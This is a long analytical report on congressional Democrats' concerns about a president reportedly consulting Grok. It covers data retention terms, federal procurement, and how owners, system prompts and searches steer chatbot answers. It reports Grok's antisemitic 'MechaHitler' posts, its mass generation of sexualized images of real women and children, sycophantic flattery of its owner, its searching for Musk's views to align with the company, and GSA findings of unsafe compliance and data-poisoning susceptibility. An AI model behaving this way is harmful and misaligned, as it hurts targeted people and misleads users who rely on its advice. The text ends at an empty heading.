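When someone types a question into the Grok app, the phone encrypts the text and sends it to a data center. An eavesdropper on the network would see only that the phone had contacted Grok. The server decrypts the text because the model can't process it in encrypted form. It then adds the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and the earlier part of the conversation, runs the model on all of it and sends back the output. The server normally stores both the questions and the answers, so the user can reopen an old chat on another device.

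SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), the current consumer terms for Grok, govern what the company may do with the stored text. SpaceXSI stands for SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC, the AI business's name in these terms now. The company last updated them on October 27, 2026, the day before the date on the lawmakers' letter, so they can't have applied to the December session. An earlier version, xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026), also took effect too late, on April 10. But the main clauses on chats are nearly the same in both versions, so the December terms were probably similar. If Trump used Grok inside X, X's separate terms applied.

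Besides the prompt and the output, the company may collect what it calls usage data, including information about the user's computer or phone. It owns this data and may share analytics derived from it with third parties. When a user logs in with an X account, the company can also receive their profile, location and post history. In April, users had to opt in to that transfer. Under the October terms, users who connect an X account agree that the company may transfer this information, "subject to disclosures".

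The clauses on user content don't limit how long the company can keep a chat that the user hasn't deleted. If the user deletes it, the company queues it for deletion, which can take up to 30 days. The October version adds an exception for anything the law requires the company to keep. The company's May privacy policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, also allows exceptions for compliance and safety. If someone deleted the December chat right after the meeting, the company's copy would ordinarily have been gone by the end of January.

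The company might have deleted a chat even if the user didn't. In April, it reserved the right to delete unpaid accounts after more than a year of inactivity. By October, it had shortened the period to 120 days and dropped the exemption for paying customers. Musk also promised to delete data in July 2026, after a test showed that Grok Build, the company's coding tool, had uploaded 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) quotes him as saying that "all user data" uploaded before then would be "completely and utterly deleted". He was probably talking about the coding tool, but if the company took him literally, it may have deleted its copy of the president's chat three months before the lawmakers asked anyone to preserve it.

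Automated systems may analyze chats for business, safety and compliance purposes. Authorized personnel may review them to improve features, investigate security incidents and misuse, or meet legal obligations. In April the company said that only "a limited number" of its personnel could do this, but it removed those words in October. Customers can no longer cite that limit, though its removal doesn't prove that more people now have access.

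The user keeps ownership of the text but grants the company an irrevocable, perpetual right to use, copy, distribute and publish it "for any purpose". Companies often draft such licences far more broadly than they intend to use them, and nothing suggests that this one publishes private chats at will. But a president on consumer terms has no firm contractual promise of secrecy. If the lawmakers are right that official prompts belong to the United States, a president probably could not grant such a licence by tapping "accept", though the company would still have the text.

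Logged-in Grok users can choose whether the company may train later models on their chats. Anyone who uses Grok without logging in gives the company full rights to do so, where the law permits. In training, a developer adjusts a model's internal numbers so that it better predicts a large body of text. One chat among billions usually has little effect on the model, but models sometimes reproduce rare passages word for word, and removing a passage after training is difficult.

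Other AI developers also use chats this way. Some let users opt out and others don't, according to an account of Stanford research published by the university's Center for Internet and Society. Jennifer King, the study's lead author, warned that sensitive information may be used for training even if the user put it in a separate file. Outsiders also can't easily check what Grok's developer, xAI, does. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, part of a project that grades AI developers on disclosure, gave the company a zero on disclosing the main sources of user data behind its models.

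### What one question could reveal

Suppose a president plans to seize the ruler of an island state. He asks a chatbot whether the palace guards would fight if American troops came for the ruler during the independence festival. Anyone who can read the log learns the target, the place, the approximate date and that the plan is to capture him, even though the president didn't paste in a classified document or use a code name. They also learn that the planners are unsure about the guards. If he then asks about the tides that week, they can guess that the troops will come by sea.

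The account details matter as much as the words. Plenty of people idly ask chatbots about wars and coups, so a question from an unknown student would be worthless to a spy. The same question becomes useful intelligence when a log ties it to a president's account and shows when and from which building it was sent.

Trump's reported question about Maduro was much less specific, with no date, place or method. He had already publicly confirmed covert CIA action, so a foreign government could have guessed that capturing Maduro was among his options. The log would still have been useful to that government because it would have shown him considering a capture while a trained force was waiting. But if he was using Musk's account, a stranger reading the log might have thought Musk had asked the question.

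### What a contract changes

A business or government customer can negotiate better terms. ConductAtlas quotes a clause from the enterprise terms under which the company automatically deletes user content within 30 days after a session ends, with some exceptions. Under the consumer terms, an account opened with a work email address may become part of the employer's enterprise subscription, and the employer's administrator can then control and monitor it.

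In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agency spending and management, issued guidance that AI contracts should bar vendors from training publicly available models on an agency's non-public data unless the agency explicitly agrees. A contract can also say where the servers are, which employees may see the data and how quickly the vendor must report a breach, so the lawmakers' question about contracts covers much of the rest of their list.

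Automatic deletion improves security, since nobody can steal a chat that no longer exists, but it makes preserving records harder. If the White House signed the enterprise terms, it could lose every chat within about a month unless it exported the prompts and outputs to its own archive first. The briefing would have to establish whether anyone does that, because a secure enterprise contract could still allow the records to be deleted.

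Vendors can change their data practices too. Axios reports that when Anthropic released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, it began keeping user data for 30 days to support safety work, even though it had agreements with several enterprise customers to retain none. Many customers might accept that reason, but an office that had relied on zero retention would have needed to notice the change and decide how to respond.

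Signing up as a government user on consumer terms would not have solved any of these problems. In the April version, the company exempted US government bodies acting in an official capacity from its clauses on governing law and courts if they could not legally accept those clauses, but this exemption gave their data no extra protection.

### Grok in the federal government

Grok was already spreading through the government when the lawmakers wrote. In July 2025, xAI announced "Grok for Government" and a $200 million contract with the Defense Department, according to FedScoop's *House Oversight Democrats demand answers on Grok’s use in government*. The company said that every federal department, agency or office could buy its tools through the General Services Administration (GSA). On September 25, 2025, xAI and the GSA announced a broader agreement that offered each agency 18 months of Grok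 for 42 cents.

The government's main security check for cloud services is the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which is separate from any agreement on price. An assessor tests the service against a standard set of security controls, and other agencies can reuse the results. FedRAMP has three levels, based on the damage a breach could do. High, the strictest, is for unclassified data whose loss could be catastrophic, such as some law enforcement and health records. A High authorization does not cover classified information, which has its own approval system.

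The Department of Agriculture was sponsoring the company's application for a High authorization in late October 2026, according to Wilkinson. A sponsor is an agency that wants to use the service and works with the vendor through the review. The application was still pending at the time of the letter, so Grok did not yet have that authorization. FedScoop notes that AI tools don't automatically need to go through FedRAMP, so an agency using Grok without FedRAMP authorization was not necessarily breaking a rule.

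Wilkinson adds that the Department of Health and Human Services, the Treasury and the Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal workforce, were using Grok to varying degrees. Employees elsewhere were less receptive to it. Her article gives no figures for any of the three agencies, so "using" could mean anything from a small trial to agency-wide use.

The Pentagon went furthest. In early 2026, Hegseth announced at SpaceX that Grok would join Google's AI inside the department's network. He also promised to make "all appropriate data" available for AI to exploit, according to a letter from six Democratic senators that Senator Ossoff's office (2026) released. The senators asked about X and about how the department would handle the possibility that SpaceX, already a defense contractor, might gain access to the department's prompts and logs. xAI's April terms call the company separate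 from X Corp., but Musk controlled both, so legal separation alone would not have reassured the senators.

By June, a Pentagon official had sworn that Grok was fit for work at the top secret level, so the government considered some version of it suitable for classified material. The lawmakers' phrase "unsecured use" would be wrong only if Trump had such a version on a government device in December.

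Democrats had been asking about these protections for a year and a half. In April 2025, 48 lawmakers wrote to OMB's director about Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, after reports that its associates were putting federal data into unapproved AI systems. They wrote that entering data into such a system "puts it into the possession of a system's operator", according to FedScoop. They also asked whether sensitive government data had been used to train Grok and called for an end to the use of AI that lacked FedRAMP approval or an equivalent, according to Nextgov's *House Dems demand DOGE ‘immediately terminate’ unauthorized AI use* (2025).

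Three months later, Garcia and Stephen Lynch, his predecessor as ranking member, signed the Oversight Democrats' letter to the General Services Administration. They suspected that agencies could adopt Grok "without following legally mandated procedures that protect privacy and cybersecurity". Their earlier questions could focus on agencies' contracts and security reviews, but Garcia was now asking about the White House, where far less is public.

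### Tools and rules inside the White House

The White House has not published a list of the chatbots its staff may use, its contracts for them or a rule about what staff may type into them. Several departments use Grok, but an agency's contract doesn't show what an adviser or a president does on a phone in the Oval Office.

In *Public Citizen's FOIA Request Seeks OMB Records on Grok AI’s Use (2026)*, the advocacy group Public Citizen asked OMB, which is part of the EOP, for completed security and privacy reviews of Grok, along with any approvals. The group wrote in July that, to its knowledge, OMB had released none of them. Its request concerns Grok's use by federal agencies, so even a full reply might not mention the president's advisers.

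The closest thing to a known rule is a general records policy that the White House counsel's office issued on April 2, 2026. In a letter with other senators, Schiff (2026) complained that the policy replaced mandatory preservation with discretionary guidelines. The senators particularly objected to its "narrow, subjective criteria" for messages on personal devices, which they said let staff choose what to save. This description comes from opponents of the policy, but if it is accurate, an aide who consulted a chatbot on a personal phone might have wide discretion over whether to keep the exchange.

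Agencies have somewhat more specific advice. Will (2026), in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*, reports that the National Archives exempted AI use for "personal convenience" from retention rules. Wilkinson explains that agencies should keep material they rely on to make decisions or conduct official business, but that they decide for themselves what counts as personal convenience. A White House policy could make the same distinction. It would then probably exempt asking a chatbot to shorten an email, but not asking it about the capture of a foreign president.

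House Oversight Committee Democrats said the briefing should cover the "preservation, security and monitoring" of prompts and responses. Outsiders can't yet tell whether the White House has an approved chatbot to monitor.

### Signal, Polymarket and China

Because so little is public, House Judiciary Committee Democrats support their security argument with examples of other people's behavior. The first is Hegseth's use of Signal, a messaging app, to share details of strikes on Yemen in March 2025. Signal encrypts messages so that only the phones in a conversation can decrypt them, which prevents even the app's operator from reading them. The details leaked because Hegseth sent them to people who didn't need them.

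A chatbot carries a different risk because its operator receives every prompt in readable form, even if the user tells nobody else. In that respect, a consumer chatbot is less private than Signal. The Signal example still shows that a senior official was willing to discuss an imminent attack on a convenient consumer app, which makes similar carelessness with a chatbot easier to imagine. It is also relevant to record preservation because Mike Waltz, then the national security adviser, had set some messages in a parallel Signal group about the same strikes to disappear after a week or a month.

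The second example is the soldier and the bets on Polymarket, a prediction market. Raskin and Garcia state as fact that the soldier used classified information to bet on Maduro's removal, but the Justice Department press release they cite only announces charges, which prosecutors still had to prove. The alleged leak didn't involve a chatbot, but it is relevant because secrets about the raid were worth money, which gives a motive for misusing a chatbot's logs. An employee at an AI company who saw a president asking about Maduro's capture could have placed the same bet, and a large bet can alert others by moving the price. No one has alleged that anyone at Musk's company misused logs.

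Only one of the three examples, Musk's business in China, concerns Grok's owner. Besides Tesla's revenue there, the lawmakers cite a *Newsweek* report that China accounted for more than half of Tesla's vehicle deliveries in 2025. That gives Beijing leverage over Musk. But he also had a lot to lose in Washington, because SpaceX depends on government contracts that a leak of military plans would put at risk.

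Whether Musk could read the log of the December session hardly matters, because according to TIME he was in the room and could have told someone from memory that Trump was thinking about capturing Maduro. His access to the log would matter for chats he did not attend, including those of White House staff who might not expect him to read them. The consumer terms mention "authorized personnel" but don't specify whether that includes the owner.

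The false report about the Chinese ship is a more relevant example, but the lawmakers cite it only to show that chatbots make mistakes. If the analyst used a commercial chatbot, its vendor may have received military secrets, which is what Raskin and Garcia feared could happen at the White House.

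## Does Grok's record bear out the letter's charges?

Strong evidence shows that Grok praised Hitler in posts and generated large numbers of sexualized images, both of which Raskin and Garcia cite in their warning about outside influence. But the lawmakers get some details wrong, and neither episode shows how well Grok answers the kind of question Trump reportedly asked.

### The "MechaHitler" posts

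In June 2025, Grok told a user that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. The answer was correct, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), an NPR report. Musk accused the chatbot of "parroting legacy media" and promised an overhaul. The lawmakers are therefore right that he was reacting to a factual answer he disliked.

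xAI changed the system prompt over the July 4 weekend. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that the new lines told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The second instruction went on to require that such claims be "well substantiated", a condition that had little effect.

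On July 8, Grok commented on an X account under the name Cindy Steinberg, which had called children killed in floods in Texas "future fascists". It pointed to the Jewish surname with "every damn time", a phrase from an antisemitic meme. When a user asked which 20th-century figure would best deal with the problem, Grok named Hitler. Asked why, it described rounding people up and sending them to camps. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character. Members of Congress from both parties wrote in a letter released by the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2025) that Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour.

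Raskin and Garcia write that Grok "advocated for a second Holocaust". NPR reported that neo-Nazi accounts "goaded" it into recommending one, a detail the lawmakers omit. This only partly excuses the chatbot, because it gave the answer about Hitler after a single leading question.

The faulty update lasted 16 hours, according to the news agency JNS. Maginative, a site that covers AI, dates its start to about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, which would put its end at about 5 p.m. Central time on July 8. That fits a report in News From The States that the company shut Grok off after that hour.

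### Whose fault it was

xAI called the outburst an accident. Its head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, told lawmakers that an unintended update had reactivated old instructions in the software connecting Grok to X, according to Jewish Insider. She called it "a bug, plain and simple". Willison (2025) reproduces the three lines the company blamed. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, so it met hate speech with more hate speech. The third asked it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. Lim wrote that the company had deleted the instructions, added tests before each release and published data about the bot for outsiders to examine.

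The lawmakers blame Musk's deliberate changes instead. The timing supports them, and xAI withdrew its new line about political incorrectness the same day. But the company's explanation is specific and plausible, and if it is right, the posts resulted from sloppy engineering rather than Musk's orders. The two explanations also overlap, because the old line and the new one both pushed Grok away from political correctness, as Musk said he wanted.

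Lim insisted that the underlying model had remained unaffected, but Musk wrote on July 12 that he had spent hours trying to fix Grok's behavior through the system prompt and that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". These statements could both be true if the update left the model alone but brought out material it had already learned from the internet. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, gave NPR much the same explanation, and pointed out that users had baited Microsoft's chatbot Tay into praising Hitler in 2016.

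Raskin and Garcia's weakest evidence on this point is their quotation from Grok, which attributed its behavior to "Elon's recent tweaks". Although the quotation is good evidence of what Grok posted, it is poor evidence of the cause, because a chatbot can't normally inspect the changes its engineers have made. It writes a plausible explanation, and many people on X were already blaming Musk's update that week.

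Grok had failed in similar ways before July. In May 2025 it questioned the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust and brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball or taxes. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt. "Hitler-friendly" is a fair, if rude, description of Grok on July 8. It is much harder to defend as a description of the chatbot Trump reportedly used five months later. By then xAI had deleted the instructions and released a new model, and the lawmakers cite no antisemitic post from after that summer.

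### How many images of children?

The second episode began in late December 2025, when X users asked Grok's public account to alter photographs of real women and children, often to show them undressed or in bikinis. Requests surged after December 31, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million Grok images over the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

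The lawmakers' figure of 23,000 images depicting children comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit that took a random sample of 20,000 images Grok produced between December 29 and January 8. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH, using AI to help classify the images, judged 12,995 to be sexualized. Of those, 101 appeared to depict children, or about half a percent of the full sample. CCDH applied that rate to an estimated total of 4.6 million images, which gives roughly 23,000.

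A different random sample would have contained a few more or fewer such images. With only 101 cases, chance alone gives a 95 percent range of about 19,000 to 28,000, so the lawmakers' number is sound as an order of magnitude. The judgments behind it are less certain, because someone had to decide from a picture whether a person was a child, which is difficult with teenagers and harder with computer-generated faces. CCDH also did not examine the prompts or the original photographs, according to Particle's *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*.

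Other researchers found a problem of similar size. Conger and her colleagues used two AI models to examine 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualized images of women, but gave no separate figure for children. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) covers another collection of more than 20,000 images, 2 percent of which Google's Gemini classified as showing people aged 18 or younger. That share includes innocent pictures, so it is compatible with CCDH's half a percent but can't confirm it.

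Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X. A judge dismissed the case, and Musk appealed. The dispute is a reason to check CCDH's method, but the group used ordinary sampling, and the independent findings are consistent with its results.

Part of the dispute is over definitions. CCDH counted an image as sexualized if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". That does not contradict CCDH's count, which includes children in bikinis. Raskin and Garcia go too far if they mean "child pornography" to cover all 23,000 images, because some would probably not meet the legal definition, which requires sexually explicit conduct. "Predilection" is also rhetoric, since these images made up about one in 200 of Grok's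 output in the sample, though even that share is appalling.

### What Musk told the engineers

The letter makes a more serious mistake about Musk's role. House Judiciary Committee Democrats write that Musk "reportedly directed Grok's engineers" to embrace making sexualized material. The wording about sexualized material comes from a Washington Post investigation, *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, which says that "xAI embraced making sexualised material". The reporters attribute the decision to the company and do not report that Musk ordered it.

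Musk was closely involved with Grok. After leaving government he was constantly at xAI's offices, sometimes sleeping there, and he promoted a metric called "user active seconds", the time people spent talking to Grok. During this push the company released flirtatious AI companions and loosened its limits on sexual content. Safety teams at X repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce sexual images of children. Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk and was fighting him for custody, said he used to show her messages telling engineers to make Grok more "based", internet slang for unapologetically blunt.

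The lawmakers could have made a better-supported charge. The Post reports that xAI's AI safety team had just two or three people for most of 2025. One person who worked with the image generator said that users had been asking Grok to undress people since the spring, and that it complied about 90 percent of the time. If that estimate is roughly right, xAI had months of warning before the flood of such images, and it would be responsible for them whether or not Musk gave the instruction that Raskin and Garcia attribute to him.

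### The Wyoming case

Raskin and Garcia also describe a Wyoming man who used Grok to make and share thousands of explicit images of "his 11-year-old stepdaughter". The stepdaughter is in her twenties. Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026), also an NPR report, describes her as one of five plaintiffs suing SpaceXAI. She alleges that her stepfather generated about 7,000 images and videos from one photograph, taken when she was about 11. Her current age doesn't make the case less grave, because the images still depict a child.

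The lawmakers also state the allegations as fact. Police charged the stepfather with child exploitation offenses, but he died two days later, so no criminal court will test the evidence against him. The civil court may still test the plaintiffs' allegations that the company sent only one report about the woman to the national clearinghouse for such cases, without the images, and failed to provide the stepfather's IP address despite officials' repeated requests. SpaceXAI did not respond to NPR.

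This is more damaging to the company than the lawmakers' summary suggests. Failing to help investigators means the company has a problem with its staff and procedures, in addition to poor safeguards in a chatbot that fails to refuse requests. The clearinghouse has complained that many online services send reports with too little information to act on, because the law does not require more.

### The response from the company and regulators

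On January 8, X restricted Grok's image tools on its platform to paying users. It then barred requests for images of real people in revealing clothing, a step that Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* dates to January 14. The next day, 29 percent of the sexualized images of children in CCDH's sample were still online. X's restrictions did not at first cover the separate Grok app. The Post found that Americans could still use the app to undress real people in images after the company announced further limits.

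xAI advertised for more safety staff. In July 2026 it also sued a user it accused of creating abuse material with Grok, Maruf reported for CNN. The man was one of four whom police in South Carolina had arrested earlier that year. NPR tested several chatbots that month with a request to put a woman in a bikini. Google's and OpenAI's refused, while the free version of Grok showed an error in loading images. That leaves it unclear whether xAI had fixed the problem or the tool had simply failed.

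In January, California's attorney general, Britain's communications regulator and the European Commission opened investigations, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. *The Trump Administration’s Grok Dilemma* (Branch, 2026) reports that French authorities searched X's offices in Paris on February 3. Branch, who works for Public Citizen, contrasts these actions with a federal government that "largely stands aside". The investigations don't establish guilt, but with so many countries involved, the matter is hard to dismiss as a quarrel between Musk and American Democrats.

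### How accurate and how partisan is Grok?

How well a chatbot refuses abusive requests doesn't show how accurately it answers questions about Venezuela. Raskin and Garcia cite no test of Grok's accuracy.

Such tests existed. In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and link. In August, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten chatbots about ten false claims, wording each question three ways. In November, Anthropic gave six models pairs of requests from opposite political sides and used its own model, Claude, to grade whether they treated both sides alike.

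| Test | Version of Grok | Grok's result | Some rivals' results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tow Center, identifying news articles | Grok 3 | Wrong on 94% of 200 excerpts | Perplexity wrong on 37% |
| NewsGuard, false claims in the news | Not specified | Repeated the claim in 33% of answers | ChatGPT 40%, Gemini 17%, Claude 10% |
| Anthropic, political even-handedness | Grok 4 | Even-handed on 96% of pairs | Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, GPT-5 89% |

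The first result is very poor, but it concerns a narrow skill and a model that xAI had replaced by the time of the Oval Office session. Grok placed in the middle of the field in NewsGuard's test, which used only 30 questions per chatbot. The most surprising result comes from Anthropic, which competes with xAI but scored Grok slightly higher than its own model, Claude. However, Anthropic's test measures whether a model treats two sides equally, not whether its answers are true.

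Grok's political leanings also changed over time. The New York Times asked different versions of Grok 41 political questions in 2025 and found that, by July 11, updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half of them and to the left on about a third. Grok 4 could therefore do well in Anthropic's test without having been equally balanced all year.

The figure closest in time to Trump's reported session came from xAI. When it released Grok 4.1 in November 2025, it said the rate of hallucinations, or false statements presented as fact, had fallen from about 12 percent to 4 percent on questions from real users seeking information. A company that chooses its own test has an incentive to pick a favorable one. Even if the figure is accurate, one error in 25 is a lot for a president who doesn't check the answers.

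Trump reportedly wanted a forecast of public feeling, and none of these tests measures how well a model can make one. A model's ability to identify news articles, which the Tow Center tested, doesn't show whether its forecast would be right.

### The campaign to keep Grok out of government

Two weeks after the Hitler posts, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The first standard includes answering factual questions truthfully and putting historical accuracy and objectivity first. The second bars models from slanting their answers in favor of "ideological dogmas".

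In Public Citizen's *Coalition Urges OMB to Block Federal Adoption of xAI's Grok*, a letter of August 28, 2025, more than 30 groups cited the order in asking the Office of Management and Budget to bar Grok from federal work. They got the order's number wrong, but they pointed to the chatbot's Holocaust denial, its "white genocide" answers and "MechaHitler". Most of the groups, as Axios noted, objected to many of Trump's policies, and they were using one of his own policies against a company he favored. That was opportunistic, but whether their argument is right depends on the text of the order.

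On September 10, senators questioned Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat, confronted him with Grok's antisemitic posts, and he replied that her examples "obviously aren't truth seeking and accurate". Ed Markey of Massachusetts showed him a Grok post that described the model as trained on conservative ideology. Kratsios answered that "if the model wasn't truth seeking or accurate", it would violate the order.

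The coalition quoted these answers in a second letter, Public Citizen's *Urgent Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2025), and called them an official acknowledgment that Grok's outputs broke the rules. In a statement on Common Dreams, Public Citizen also claimed that Kratsios said "multiple times" that Grok violates the order, but he never says so in the quoted exchanges. He conceded that particular posts were untruthful and gave Markey a conditional answer about the model. The concession still matters because it came from the administration's own adviser.

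In February 2026, after the sexualized images, the groups complained in Public Citizen's *Third Letter Sent to OMB Urging the Suspension and Removal of Grok* that the budget office had still not told agencies to stop using the chatbot. They cited a separate rule from that office that requires agencies to stop using an AI system if they can't adequately reduce its risks. They also asked for a formal investigation and the results of any safety tests. That month, six senators asked in the letter from Senator Ossoff's office whether the Pentagon had reviewed these incidents and compared Grok with other systems before adopting it.

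The budget office's guidance on the executive order made a ban unlikely. According to Lawfare, the guidance lets vendors evaluate their own performance and gives existing contracts a "free pass". The order also covers only what agencies buy, so it would not have applied if Musk opened Grok on his own phone in the Oval Office.

### The case for buying it

The General Services Administration defended its deal with xAI by arguing that wide access to advanced models would make government more efficient and help America win the AI race (GSA, 2025). xAI also promised engineers to help agencies use the models. The agency had similar agreements with xAI's competitors. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic charged $1 and Google 47 cents, and that the agency preferred short contracts so that no single model would dominate. This approach is reasonable because the technology changes every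 few months, and an agency that can switch between models is less exposed to the faults of any one of them.

Besides competition, White House pressure appears to have helped put Grok on offer. Landymore writes that the agency quietly dropped Grok from a list of approved vendors after the Hitler posts. Josh Gruenbaum, a senior official there, then emailed his team that Grok needed to go back on the schedule "ASAP per the WH". The email, which Wired obtained, doesn't show who in the White House asked for this, or why.

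The agency's reviewers later found problems more relevant to Trump's session than anything in Raskin and Garcia's account of Grok's past. A report reproduced by the AI Incident Database describes an internal review that found "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", meaning that without added safeguards Grok too readily did what users asked. Officials also considered it too sycophantic and too easy to manipulate, according to Futurism's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. A letter from Senator Warren's office quotes the Journal's report that testing showed Grok was more susceptible than other models to "data poisoning", in which someone corrupts the data a model relies on.

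Gruenbaum replied that the agency rigorously evaluates frontier models, had followed its procedures and would keep Grok on the schedule. Without the full review, outsiders can't tell how far Grok trailed its rivals. But sycophancy is a serious fault in a model advising a president who already favors a plan, and Raskin and Garcia don't include it among their three grounds for concern.

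## How can the owner of a chatbot, or the way a question is put, change its advice?

Raskin and Garcia call chatbots "highly manipulable", and House Judiciary Committee Democrats claim there is "ample evidence" that designers can make them serve commercial, political or personal agendas. An owner can do this through the chatbot's training, its system prompt and what it looks up. Users can also skew an answer by how they ask, often without meaning to.

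### Training

A developer chooses the text a model learns from, and adding or dropping sources changes what the model can draw on. Later, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the ones rated higher. If the ratings favor flattery or one party's views, the model becomes more likely to produce them.

Musk's company, xAI, controls both stages for Grok. In June 2025 Musk vowed to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and to retrain Grok on the result. The lawmakers quote this vow as part of the change that preceded Grok's Hitler posts, but xAI made that change by editing the system prompt, which takes minutes. Retraining a model on rewritten data is a much bigger job, and the lawmakers cite no evidence that Musk did it.

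Outsiders can rarely see a developer's data or ratings. They can compare answers before and after an update, but a difference doesn't show whether anyone intended it. Some developers publish copies of their models from different stages of training, and Parikh (2026) tested four such series in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*. With one model, saying that the user had already settled on a choice raised agreement by 19 points before a stage of training on preferred answers and by 42 points after it. Ratings can therefore make a model more compliant even if nobody intends it.

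### The system prompt

The operator can change the system prompt at any time, and the new instructions apply to every conversation. According to WUSF (2025), a Florida public radio station, Grok once named "misinformation and disinformation" as the greatest threat to Western civilization. Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer became "low fertility rates", a concern he often raises. WUSF doesn't explain how the company changed the answer, but a new prompt would be the quickest way.

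The New York Times isolated the effect of these instructions by asking Grok 41 political questions under xAI's old system prompts. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that, when asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to choose under the prompt from mid-May 2025 but blamed the left under the one from July 6. A business version without these instructions gave much more neutral answers, close to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. So Trump might have received different advice from different versions of Grok on the same evening.

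Even one employee can sometimes change a chatbot's prompt. The Decoder reports that a staff member acting alone made the "unauthorized modification" behind Grok's "white genocide" answers.

Outsiders have a better chance of noticing changes to Grok's prompts than changes to its training, because the company has published prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. SpaceXAI still has prompts there for its chat assistant and its bot on X. In July 2025, Grok 4's prompt called for sources representing all sides of a controversial question, but also included the warning about biased media. On a question about Venezuela, that warning could lead Grok to discount journalists who had interviewed people there.

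But the published prompts may be incomplete. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the programmer Simon Willison points out that a line xAI blamed for the Hitler posts was missing from the published history. He recommends that xAI publish each new prompt automatically. Until a company does that, outsiders have to ask the chatbot the same questions many times to know whether its instructions have changed.

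### What the chatbot looks up

Grok can search the web and X before answering, and it then works from the text it finds. The company chooses the search tools, and Musk also controls X, including how it ranks posts. Anyone else can try to influence the results by publishing pages or posts for Grok to find.

In July 2025, days after xAI released Grok 4, users noticed it looking up Musk's opinions. When the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked it about Israel and the Palestinians, 54 of its 64 citations concerned Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). Willison reproduced the behavior on his first attempt, when he asked which side Grok supported and requested a one-word answer. Grok wrote in its displayed reasoning that it had no personal opinions, then searched X for Musk's posts on the conflict and answered "Israel".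 In another user's test, it looked for its own earlier posts instead and answered "Palestine".

The prompt Willison obtained did not tell Grok to consult Musk's views. He guessed that the model connected its own name with xAI, and xAI with its owner. xAI gave much the same explanation on July 15. It said that when asked what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinion, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order "to align itself with the company". If that is right, an owner's views can influence a chatbot's answers even when no one has instructed it to follow them.

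The wording of the question mattered too. When Willison asked Grok whom "one" should support, instead of whom it supported, Grok ran several searches and produced a table of arguments for both sides.

xAI responded by adding an instruction that answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis", and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Willison (2025) reproduces the new lines. The company had also promised a fix to the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

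Grok's bias toward Musk reappeared in November, a few weeks before the Oval Office session. It told users on X that he was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and smarter than Albert Einstein. Musk wrote that Grok had been "manipulated by adversarial prompting", meaning questions designed to trip it up. Engadget doubted this in *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*, because the questions looked straightforward and the praise began around the release of Grok 4.1. Either users could manipulate Grok, as its owner claimed, or xAI's July fix hadn't removed the bias.

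Users noticed Grok 4 looking up Musk's posts because the app displayed its searches. Someone reading only the final answer would probably have missed it. Those posts would not have been a neutral source on Maduro, since Musk had called the Venezuelan leader a dictator in July 2024. Maduro blocked X in Venezuela the following month, so a search of X might also have overrepresented exiles. Nobody has reported whether Grok searched anything before answering Trump.

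A government can also pressure chatbot makers. In letters to the heads of Google's parent company, OpenAI, Anthropic and others, Markey (2025), a Democratic senator, argued that Trump's order against "woke" AI gave the companies a financial incentive to avoid answers that would upset his administration. He gave no example of a company changing an answer for this reason. But any company that wants federal contracts does have this incentive, and a president who consults its chatbot could end up with answers that reflect his own preferences.

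### Sycophancy

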